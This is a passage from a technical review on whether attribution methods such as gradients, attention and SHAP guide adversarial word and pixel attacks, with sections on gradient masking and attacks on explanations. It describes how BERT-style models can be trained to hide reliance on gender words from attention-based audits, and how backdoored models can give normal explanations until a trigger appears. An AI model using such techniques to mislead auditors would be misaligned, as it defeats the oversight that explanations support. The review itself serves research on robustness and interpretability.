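In the merged model, each word's integrated-gradients score is BERT's score plus the facade's. The facade's scores must add up to the change in its output between baseline and input, which is close to zero if the output is nearly constant. Individual scores could still be large and cancel out, but BERT's scores evidently outweighed the facade's. When Wang and colleagues shrank BERT's gradients by fine-tuning, this protection weakened. The first word then had the highest score in 47.8% of the sentiment texts, but in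 only 5.6% of the inference texts.

Wang and colleagues credit the resistance to implementation invariance, the property that two models with the same output on every input get the same scores. Plain gradients have this property too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The merged model's outputs are only nearly equal to the original's, and a small difference in output can greatly change the slope at a single point but not the average slope over a long path.

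Deletion scores, LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients should hardly affect them. Wang and colleagues say this too but didn't test it. But these methods query the model on texts with words missing, where the facade's output may be less uniform than on ordinary text. Still, a large disagreement between a deletion ranking and a gradient ranking would be a useful warning, and Wang and colleagues advise auditors to use methods as varied as possible.

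### Gradient masking

Some defences for image classifiers leave an attacker without useful gradients but don't remove the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

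One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of bits. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no bit, so the encoding's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers trained a network with this encoding on adversarial examples (adversarial training), then attacked it with a gradient method adapted to the bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was still 80% accurate when each pixel value could shift by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

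Adversarial examples made on a different network, without using the defended network's gradients, reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then ran the defended network unchanged but replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Anyone who ran only the designers' attack would have badly overestimated the network's robustness.

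The defended network's true derivative is zero almost everywhere, which is accurate for tiny changes but doesn't help an attacker. The ramp's slope is wrong for tiny changes but roughly right for the larger ones the attacker can make. Facade gradients have the opposite fault, because they are exact for tiny changes but misleading for changes to whole words. So if guided search works because gradients are faithful, they have to be faithful to changes of the size the search makes, which a correct derivative may not be.

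Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. An attack without gradients may do better than one with them, or a single large step may do better than many small ones. An attack with no limit on the size of the change may fail on some images, when it should always succeed because it can turn any image into any other. Random sampling may also find adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, so random search tests the gradient as well as the ranking.

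### Masking since 2025

Gradient masking still occurs, sometimes unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on voting systems, reports that a ResNet-20 network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack that could change the pixels without limit, when the expected accuracy was 0%. The paper attributes the problem to the attacks' loss function.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of using the ordinary loss. PGD, which takes many small steps along the gradient, left an ordinary network with 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the reward-trained one with 56%. But examples PGD made on the ordinary network cut the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8%. The Square attack, which changes random patches and needs no gradient,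 left both networks with about 12% accuracy. Square used a different measure of the size of a change, so the transferred examples are the fairer comparison with PGD.

So the failures were still there, but PGD was bad at finding them. To explain this, Zou and colleagues compared successive gradients during an attack. On the ordinary network, these pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the last, and the gradients were also much smaller. A stronger gradient attack, APGD, could still use them, reducing the reward-trained network's accuracy to 17%, close to the 15% it left on the ordinary network. Reward training may also add some real robustness when combined with adversarial training. Networks trained both ways kept 32% accuracy under the Square attack, compared with 20% for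 adversarial training alone.

Running a second attack that doesn't use the model's gradients can distinguish gradient masking from real robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image before classifying it. One defence withstood attacks that used gradients computed through it, but collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. For another, the true gradients gave the best attack or came a close second, which suggests that its robustness was not just masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared gradient-based PGD with SPSA, which estimates a slope from the outputs at a few random nearby points. SPSA was weaker on nearly every type of model, as expected when gradients are sound, but the comparison exposed masking in one type.

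Gradient masking supports the claim that gradients guide these attacks, because the attacks fail when the gradients are misleading. The support is stronger for images than for text, because an image attack uses the gradient to set the direction of thousands of small changes at once. It couldn't test those changes one by one, as a word attack tests synonyms.

### Attacks on explanations in 2025 and 2026

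An attacker can also change the input instead of the model, so that the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't. Sarpong and Commey explain why this is easy for gradient scores on ReLU networks. The output of such a network is made of connected linear pieces, and a small step from one piece to the next barely changes the output but abruptly changes the gradient.

Integrated gradients are vulnerable to this kind of attack. The attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only a classifier's predictions and explanations. It takes an image from the class that the classifier ranked second, finds that image's most important pixels with the same explanation method, and blends them faintly into the original image. A single step changed saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP far more than random noise did, without changing the predicted class. Part of the change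 may be legitimate, though, because a photograph of a dog with faint traces of a cat contains new evidence, which a faithful explanation might well reflect.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and tried to steer its heatmaps towards irrelevant regions. Predicted probabilities changed by at most 0.004. The overlap between the most important patches before and after the attack ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 means no change, so on some datasets the heatmap hardly moved. Removing the term meant to move the heatmap made it move more, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79 for the full attack, so it isn't clear how much of the movement the attack steers.

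Other attacks control both the prediction and the explanation. In *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) made vision transformers misclassify images while the heatmaps still resembled those of the unaltered images. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, Zheng, Li and Liu (2026) produced a coherent heatmap that seemed to justify the wrong answer. Their altered images also fooled networks they hadn't used to make the images, including one standard vision transformer 79.4% of the time. A tester who looks for failures by checking for strange heatmaps would miss both kinds of attack.

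Someone who controls the model can go further. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes backdoored models that give correct predictions and normal explanations until a particular pattern appears in the input, then give a prediction and an explanation that the attacker chose. The explanation therefore need not reveal the pattern. Model manipulation can also alter the synthetic images that show what excites a neuron. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) made the image for a "wolf spider" neuron resemble a Dalmatian while largely preserving the network's accuracy. Researchers have manipulated attention weights too.

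Methods that only query outputs, such as LIME and SHAP, can also be misled because they rely on artificial inputs that often look unlike real data. A dishonest developer can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on artificial ones. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an attack of this kind, which makes a protected feature such as race or gender look unimportant. It also tests AXE, a method for scoring explanations, which always rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) distorts SHAP scores and fairness measures by subtly shuffling a model's outputs after the model has produced them. A tester facing a model that behaves well only on artificial inputs would do better to change only the protected feature in realistic records and compare the predictions.

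## Attention weights as a guide to failures

An attacker who can read a model's attention weights can use them to rank the input words without extra queries or a gradient calculation. The ranking is useful partly to the extent that attention reflects which words affect the output, and researchers have argued about whether it does since 2019.

### Three papers from 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs (LSTMs that read text in both directions) with a single attention layer and compared the attention weights with gradient and deletion scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half.

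| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| SNLI inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

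The ranges cover the different labels. Agreement is much better in the simpler model, which processes each word separately before attention combines them. Gradient and deletion scores also agreed with each other more than either did with attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace concede that a long tail of irrelevant words may depress τ, and that the rankings might agree better on the top few words. This matters for guided search because an attacker usually changes only a few words and doesn't care how the rest are ranked.

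A second experiment changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative film review, the model attended heavily to "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" gave the same output, and shuffling the weights at random typically moved it by only 0.006. Across the datasets, there were often weights almost as different from the originals as possible that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis.

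Some algebra shows how this can happen. These networks turn each word into a hidden state, average the hidden states using the attention weights, and pass the average to a final linear layer. Let $s_i$ be the score for the label that word $i$'s hidden state would produce by itself. The score for the text is then $f=\sum_i\alpha_i s_i$. If we erase word $i$'s weight and rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again, the score falls by

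$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(s_i-f)$$

A large weight has a large effect only if the word's hidden state also differs from the average. Suppose three words have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If their scores are 3, 0 and −1, erasing the first weight and rescaling the others to sum to 1 changes the text's score from 2.0 to −0.33. If their scores are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, the same erasure changes the text's score only from 2.01 to 2.03. We should expect the second case when a BiLSTM has spread the evidence through the whole text before attention is applied, so that the hidden state for "was" also carries information about "waste".

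Serrano and Smith (2019) erased weights this way in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, using networks that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. In networks with attention over sentences, erasing the largest weight changed the label in a modest share of texts. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasing the largest weight nor erasing a randomly chosen one changed the label.

They then erased weights in ranked order until the label changed, much like a guided search inside the network. Attention order often needed fewer erasures than random order. But ranking the weights by gradient (how fast the output changes with each weight) usually worked much better. In every network that mixed information between words or sentences before applying attention, gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention order did. Attention order roughly matched or beat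 gradient order only in networks without that mixing. An attacker can only edit the text, not erase a hidden state, so if the evidence has spread to many positions, the position with the most attention may not be the word worth editing.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else, so it would never produce weights that someone inserted by hand. Many different weightings must also give the same result, because the network reduces each review to one number, and the average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

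To make the test fairer, they trained complete networks to copy an ordinary network's outputs while using different attention weights. These networks lost no real accuracy, although their attention usually couldn't differ as much as hand-inserted weights could without affecting the outputs. They also found that attention made little difference on some datasets. Forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News.

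Their most useful test for guided search gave the attention weights to a different network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB, this network reached an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's weights. With weights from the network trained to attend differently, it reached only 0.700. Ordinary attention evidently gives more weight to words that are informative about the label, and another model can use those weights. As with the borrowed attention weights in Maheshwary and colleagues' attack, part of the weights' value may therefore be general knowledge about reviews.

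The alternative weights matter less to an attacker, who can't change the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed, because changing a word changes both. The attacker needs to know whether replacing words with high attention changes the output. This could be true even if many other weightings would have given the same output for the original text.

### Models trained to hide their attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to put almost no attention on chosen words while still using them. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

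$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of words to hide, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is about 4.6 if those words receive 99% of the attention and 0.01 if they receive 1%.

The network needs the hidden words in each task. One task was to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', with the same kind of gender bias built into the data as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Another was to identify a person's gender, with labels taken from the pronouns. In a third, each film review had an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia attached, and the hidden words were those of the review. The table gives accuracy, with the hidden words' share of attention in brackets, for $\lambda=0.1$.

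| Task and model | Hidden words removed | Ordinary training | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.001%) |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8% | 100% (80.8%) | 99.9% (under 0.001%) |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
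| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (under 0.01%) |

BERT kept its accuracy on all three tasks, and the BiLSTM lost a lot of accuracy only on sentiment. Accuracy drops when the hidden words are missing, so the networks must still have been using them. However, the experiments used a slightly modified BERT. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the hidden words and the other words to stop information leaking from the hidden words, and they manipulated only the attention paid by the special token that BERT uses for classification.

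The manipulation also fooled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with the ordinary BiLSTM's attention highlighted and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. When they saw the manipulated attention, they judged that gender had influenced 0%, although that network relied on gender too. They gave the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing the real factors, not far below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

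The networks avoided the penalty in at least two ways. A BiLSTM can pass information from "she" to neighbouring words before attention is applied. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 50% for a simpler network that cannot pass information this way. That network had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights. In a weighted sum, a vector of length 50 with a weight of 0.01 contributes as much as a vector of length 1 with a weight of 0.5.

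Neither trick should work against a deletion score. Deleting "she" removes its long vector from the sum, and in the BiLSTM it also removes the information "she" would have passed to its neighbours. An auditor could therefore compare the attention and deletion rankings, as with the facade.

The experiment shows only that attention can mislead in a model trained to make it mislead, and ordinary models aren't trained with such a penalty. But both routes exist in ordinary networks, which also move information between positions and give words vectors of different lengths. Nothing in ordinary training forces the attention weights to reflect either. Whether the weights mislead in practice has to be measured on ordinary models, and the correlations that Jain and Wallace found suggest that the answer depends a lot on how much mixing between positions happens before the attention layer.

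### Attacks that follow attention

Roth and colleagues describe a 2019 attack by Hsieh and colleagues that ranks words by the target model's own attention, averaged over the heads of one layer. Ranking words from highest to lowest attention worked best. So attention has some connection with the positions where a model is easy to break, at least for the models in that study. This ranking is hard to compare with others because the random-order experiments of Yoo and colleagues didn't include attention.

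*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-Attack, which attacks models that answer questions about a passage. It gives every word in the passage an attention score and a deletion score, puts both on a common scale and adds them. It then targets the five words with the highest totals, using replacements that BERT suggests. On SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, QA-Attack cut the F1 score of the T5 model's answers from 88.9 to 4.7, while the best competing attack cut it to 5.4.

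Li and colleagues also ran the attack with each score on its own. The combination did better than attention alone or deletion alone for every number of target words they tried, both on SQuAD and on yes-or-no questions. All three versions improved as the number of words rose. They didn't include a random-order control, so we can't tell how much of the damage is due to any of the rankings.

The gain from combining the scores is evidence that attention adds something, but we'd expect a gain from almost any informative second score that makes different mistakes. Suppose each score equals a word's true vulnerability plus an error, and the two errors are independent with equal variance. Averaging the scores then halves the variance of the error. Attention is worth adding here because it correlates only weakly with deletion, even though that weak correlation looks bad for attention as an explanation.

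The gain also doesn't show that attention to a word caused the answer. Attention in a question-answering network may simply pick out the part of the passage that deals with the question, where changes are more likely to affect the answer however the network uses its attention weights. QA-Attack also takes attention from a T5 network trained for question answering and uses it against BERT and LongT5 as well, so at least some of the targets were attacked using another network's attention.

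Some of the attack's successes may not be failures of the target model. For the question "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?", the attack changed "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" in the passage, and the model answered "William I of Normandy", which is a reasonable reading of the altered passage. A ranking that finds the words relevant to the answer will help an attack make changes like this, and the attack's score doesn't distinguish the resulting answers from real mistakes.

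### Attention in newer transformers

The networks in the 2019 dispute mostly had one attention layer. A transformer has many layers with several heads each, so the weights in any one layer give only part of the route from a word to the output. Attention rollout tries to follow the whole route. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$, mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the layers together:

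$$R=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\tfrac12A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12I\Big)$$

The identity matrix stands for the residual connection, which carries each token's representation to the next layer unchanged. A word's score is the total that flows from it to all positions.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, the attention-based score, rollout, was worse than gradients at finding swapped words. The target models were RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT. On Yelp reviews with up to six altered words, the gradient's top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered ones. Rollout's success dropped sharply as the number of alterations grew, and its top 20 included fewer than 40% of the altered words in the most heavily altered reviews.

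The paper's detector uses the top-ranked words to decide whether somebody has tampered with a text. Averaged over its three datasets and two models, the detector's accuracy was as follows:

| How the detector chose words | Word-swapping attacks | Character-changing attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| Attention rollout | 75.9% | 85.4% |
| Attention times its gradient (Grad-SAM) | 82.3% | 89.3% |
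| Gradient norm | 86.3% | 92.9% |

On word swaps, rollout scored only 1.3 points higher than choosing words at random, while the gradient scored almost 12 points higher. Most of rollout's lead on character changes comes from a single combination, DeBERTa on AG News, where it narrowly beat the gradient. Detection accuracy is an indirect measure of ranking quality, though. The two rose together on AG News and Yelp, but the relationship was weak on IMDB and absent for character changes.

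The comparison may also favour gradients because of how the attacks choose their targets. TextFooler, one of the two word-swapping attacks, ranks words by deletion, and the other, BERT-Attack, was designed to rank them by masking, which is nearly the same thing. The altered words therefore mostly have high deletion scores. In the BiLSTMs of Jain and Wallace, gradients agreed with deletion better than attention did. If the same holds in RoBERTa, gradients would find these words more easily even if attention were just as good at locating other weak points. The character-changing attack, DeepWordBug, instead compares the model's output on the text before and after each word is added. This might partly explain why attention did relatively better there.

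A simpler reason to expect the gradient to help is that attention has no sign and doesn't depend on the label. In the invented review "Slow start, superb cast, lovely ending", a classifier might well attend to "slow" because it matters for the sentiment. But deleting "slow" raised the probability of "positive", so an attacker who began there would waste queries on a word that was already helping the attack. Multiplying attention by its gradient makes the score depend on the label. In the earlier notation, it ranks words by something like $\alpha_is_i$ instead of $\alpha_i$.

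Adding gradients also makes attention-based explanations of image models more faithful. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) divided the pixels of an image into ten groups by attribution score, blanked out each group separately, and checked whether groups with higher scores had larger effects on the prediction. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and random attributions score close to 0. On ImageNet, attention from the last layer scored 0.18 and rollout scored 0.25. Adding the gradient to the last layer's attention raised its score to 0.38, and using gradients with attention from all layers gave 0.46.

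But gradient methods that don't use attention did worse than attention in that study. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. So the advantage of gradients in *GPS* doesn't carry over to every transformer. It also isn't clear that we can learn much about the small pixel changes in a typical attack by blanking out a tenth of an image.

Neither study tested the scores as guides to an attack. That would take the same search with both rankings and a random order.

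### An attack on a model with manipulated attention

None of these papers reports an attention-guided attack on a model with manipulated attention. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent for gradients when they ran HotFlip on a BERT model with a facade. The biased occupation classifiers of Pruthi and colleagues would be a good place to try the attention version, because we already know one kind of word that both versions of the model rely on.

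Suppose a 60-word biography has four words that reveal gender, and changing any one of them flips the label, while changing any other word doesn't. A search in random order reaches the first of the four after about 12 words on average, and it finds one within 20 words 81% of the time. The ordinary model gives gender words about half its attention, so a search that tries the words with the most attention first should reach one almost immediately. In the manipulated model, the four words would probably rank last, so the same search would first reach one at the 57th word and would never find the bias within a 20-word limit.

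A result like this would show that the search was using the attention weights. If the manipulation made little difference, that would favour the view that the search finds failures mainly by testing replacements. The experiment needs a random order on the ordinary model too, as the facade experiment did.

Pruthi and colleagues change the training of the whole network, which might also change its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by adding their facade to a finished model. Running random-order and deletion-guided attacks on networks trained with and without the change would show whether the weaknesses differ. If those attacks succeed equally often on both networks and only the attention-guided attack does worse on the changed one, the misleading attention is the likely cause.

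Most models don't come with a known list of words to hide. For these, Pruthi and colleagues suggest penalising attention to the few words that an ordinary model attends to most. The same test could then run on ordinary film reviews, where earlier attacks provide success rates and query counts for comparison.

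## Whether more faithful attributions find failures faster

If guided search works because attributions are faithful, the methods that do best on faithfulness tests should also be the best at guiding search to a model's failures. Testing this requires ranking the same attribution methods by faithfulness and by usefulness to an attacker, with some assurance that the two rankings measure different things. It doesn't require tampering with the model's gradients or attention.

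### The smallest change that breaks a classifier

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measured how small a change an attacker needs when only the top-ranked features may change. Let $S$ be those features and $\kappa(x)$ the label. The smallest successful change has size

$$\epsilon^*_S=\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad\kappa(x+\delta)\neq\kappa(x)\ \text{ and }\ \delta_i=0\ \text{ for all } i\notin S$$

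In formal explainability, this is the distance at which $S$ becomes a flipping set. Hsieh and colleagues let $S$ grow from 5% to 45% of an image's pixels and took the area under the resulting curve. A small area means that the ranking put vulnerable pixels first. They estimated the minimum distance with PGD because nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. PGD can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it.

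They also ran deletion and insertion tests on the same methods, filling removed pixels with random values. These are the averages over 100 ImageNet photographs for a ResNet classifier:

| Ranking | Smallest successful change (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 45.5 | 276.8 | 86.2 |
| Counterfactual | 46.1 | 281.1 | 97.3 |
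| Integrated gradients | 46.3 | 256.5 | 109.9 |
| Expected gradients | 48.8 | 244.9 | 150.8 |
| Random | 56.1 | 314.8 | 31.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.5 | 290.1 | 63.9 |
| SHAP | 60.0 | 143.3 | 28.1 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 158.0 | 615.1 | 136.0 |

Expected gradients average integrated gradients over many baselines. The counterfactual method searches for a nearby input with a different label and scores the features that had to change. Meaningful perturbation learns a mask over the image.

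The rankings were usually useful to an attacker, but on these photographs, the hardest data, leave-one-out, SHAP and meaningful perturbation were worse guides than a random order. On handwritten digits (MNIST), all seven methods beat random, with scores from 91 to 177 against 194 for a random order. On Yahoo Answers, where a BiLSTM sorts text by topic, all six methods tested beat random, with scores from 2.9 to 4.0 against 7.6.

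If the prediction is right, then for any two methods, the one with the better deletion score should also allow the smaller change. This holds in 17 of 21 pairs on MNIST, but in only 11 of 21 on ImageNet, which is about chance, and 4 of 15 on Yahoo Answers. Using insertion scores instead gives a similar result on ImageNet, 10 of 21. These counts are crude because there are few methods and some of the gaps are tiny. SHAP's result on ImageNet is harder to dismiss, since SHAP had by far the best deletion score and still guided the attack worse than chance.

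Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's deletion score comes from pixels that are easy to disturb but meaningless. This seems slightly at odds with their other result, because such pixels should have allowed a small change to succeed. Perhaps SHAP found pixels that matter when random values replace them, but not when an attacker shifts them slightly. The impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients can't explain the result by itself, since integrated gradients did well here.

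A linear model shows why the plain gradient does so well on this measure. If the score is $w\cdot x+b$ and lies a distance $m$ above the threshold, the smallest successful change confined to $S$ has size $m/\lVert w_S\rVert_2$. The best set of $k$ features is therefore the $k$ with the largest absolute weights, which are also the $k$ that the gradient ranks highest. A related reason, given by Hsieh and colleagues, is that the gradient needs no baseline. Integrated gradients multiply each score by $x_i-x'_i$, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even in a picture of a black dog, although an attacker can still lighten those pixels.

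The best guide also depends on what the attacker may change. In the Yahoo Answers test, the attack could move word embeddings to any nearby point, even if no real word was there. Of the six methods, the gradient did best and leave-one-out did worst. When Yoo and colleagues swapped whole words, deletion usually beat the gradient.

### Adding the attribution map to the image

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, dispensed with rankings and added the attribution map $a$ itself to the image, over and over:

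$$x_{s+1}=x_s+\varepsilon a,\qquad\varepsilon=0.1$$

One study treats an attribution method as more faithful the further it lowers a model's accuracy. The study compared six methods with random noise on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, using an ordinary ResNet-18, another trained on noisy images and a Bayesian network. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, consistently lowered accuracy more than noise did. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) and Grad-CAM did not.

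Methods that stay close to the gradient have an advantage in this test. For a small step, the output changes by about $\varepsilon\,g\cdot a$, where $g$ is the gradient and $a$ is the attribution map. Among maps of the same length, that product is largest when $a$ points along $g$, so adding the gradient map is, up to a sign, a step of a gradient attack. Multiplying the gradient by the input generally changes its direction. With $g=(3,4)$ and $x=(1,\,0.1)$, a step of length 1 along the gradient changes a linear output by 5, while the same step along gradient times input, $(3,\,0.4)$, changes it by 3.5. The second map could still describe each pixel's contribution more accurately. The formula also doesn't scale the maps to the same length, so a map with larger numbers changes the image more.

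Nielsen and colleagues expected the plain gradient to perform best because it works on the unmodified trained network. I think that is a reason to call the gradient accurate about tiny changes, but it doesn't settle whether the gradient explains the prediction.

Their deletion and insertion results contradicted each other. On the ordinary ResNet, integrated gradients came first of six on deletion and last on insertion. Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random on deletion but was the only method significantly better than random on insertion. On EvalAttAI, SmoothGrad came first and Grad-CAM came last. Because a different method came first on each test, "the more faithful method" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a test, and anyone who chose after seeing which method found failures faster could pick a test that confirms the prediction.

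### Random orders in faithfulness tests

A random order is as useful a control for a faithfulness test as for an attack, and attributions sometimes beat it easily. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that attribution order clearly beat random order on both deletion and insertion across 30 sales series from a panel of 174,685. The series were drawn at random, so they were not picked for being easy to explain.

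He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, found the opposite on harder data. They tested ten methods by removing the top-scoring tenth of the features. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, removing random pixels lowered the model's confidence more than removing the pixels chosen by most of the methods. In one example, a network that detects security flaws in code classified a passage as vulnerable with complete confidence. Removing the fifth of the words ranked highest by either a saliency map or integrated gradients cut that confidence by 72%, while removing a random fifth cut it by 88%.

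He and colleagues attribute this to the damaged inputs. Their detector flagged 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images as unlike the training data, but 64% of the images with pixels removed. They conclude that the test is broken, since a random choice can never be a good explanation. But an attacker whose rules allow such inputs would conclude that removing pixels at random breaks this model better than following the attributions.

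The choice of filler for removed pixels can reverse whether a method beats random order on a deletion test. In the MNIST experiments of Hsieh and colleagues, SHAP had the best deletion score when they painted removed pixels black, 66 against 453 for random order. When they painted them white, SHAP scored 648, worse than random's 496. The counterfactual method improved from 841 with black to 101 with white. MNIST digits are white on black, and painting a black pixel black changes nothing, so a method gets no credit for picking out background pixels under a black filler. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that the ranking of methods on deletion and insertion tests is highly sensitive to the choice of filler.

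Retraining the network on the damaged images should remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it also lets the network learn from the pixels that remain. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues repeated ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, with 90% of the pixels removed. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random. They attribute this to ROAR removing the highest-scoring pixels first, which leaves pixels with large negative scores. Those pixels often lie on the object, so the retrained network learns to recognise it from them.

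Their corrected version keeps the top-ranked pixels instead and retrains only the network's last layer, so most of the original model stays unchanged. They also do the reverse, removing pixels in order of score size, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves. A larger gap is better, and a random order would give about zero. The plain gradient came last on all five combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 2.8, against 21.5 for integrated gradients and 30.1 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

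The plain gradient is the clearest evidence against the prediction. In ImageNet experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, it allowed the smallest successful changes of any existing method, yet it did worst on another team's faithfulness test, which was designed to exclude adversarial effects. The two teams used different samples and perhaps different versions of ResNet, so the comparison is loose. But if attributions were useful to a gradient attack because they were faithful in the sense measured by that test, the plain gradient should have been a poor guide.

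The ranking of methods also changed with the network. On Swin-T, a vision transformer, the score for integrated gradients fell to 3.3, barely distinguishable from random, while the smoothed version kept its score of 30.1. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects along the path may cancel, and illustrate this with $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$. At $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline, integrated gradients give both inputs zero, although setting either one to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Someone relying on those scores to choose which inputs to change would have no reason to try either one.

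One small experiment, by He and colleagues, does support the prediction. They trained a network on aeroplanes pasted over coasts and cats pasted over bedrooms, and it learned to rely mainly on the backgrounds. It was 90% accurate on backgrounds alone and 58% accurate on objects alone. They then compared ordinary integrated gradients with a smoothed and squared version. The smoothed and squared version did better on their own faithfulness tests, and its attributions also matched the background much more closely, with a similarity score of 0.81 against 0.25. The faithfulness tests don't depend on deleting features, and two of them implant a trigger pattern in the network and check whether the attributions follow it, so doing well on them doesn't guarantee a close match to the background. But this is one pair of methods on one network, and nobody used either method's attributions to search for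 failures.

### Rankings from untrained networks

An attribution method can fail in a more basic way, by producing much the same map whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checking how the maps change. If a map stays the same, it can't reflect anything the network learned in the randomised layers.

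Hsieh and colleagues ran a version of the check that randomises only the last layer. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.49 for leave-one-out, 0.30 for the plain gradient and integrated gradients, and 0.11 for SHAP. SHAP therefore depended most on the trained weights by this check, yet it was worse than random at guiding the attack on ImageNet. Dependence on the weights is a minimum requirement for a faithful score, but evidently isn't enough to make the score a good guide.

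In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) applied the same idea to neural networks that plan delivery routes. At each step, the network chooses which of 50 customers to visit next, within limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi scored the customers with a plain gradient, altered the top-scoring customer's data and reran the step. This changed the decision in 46% to 52% of steps across six networks. Altering the top five customers raised the rate only to between 47% and 56%.

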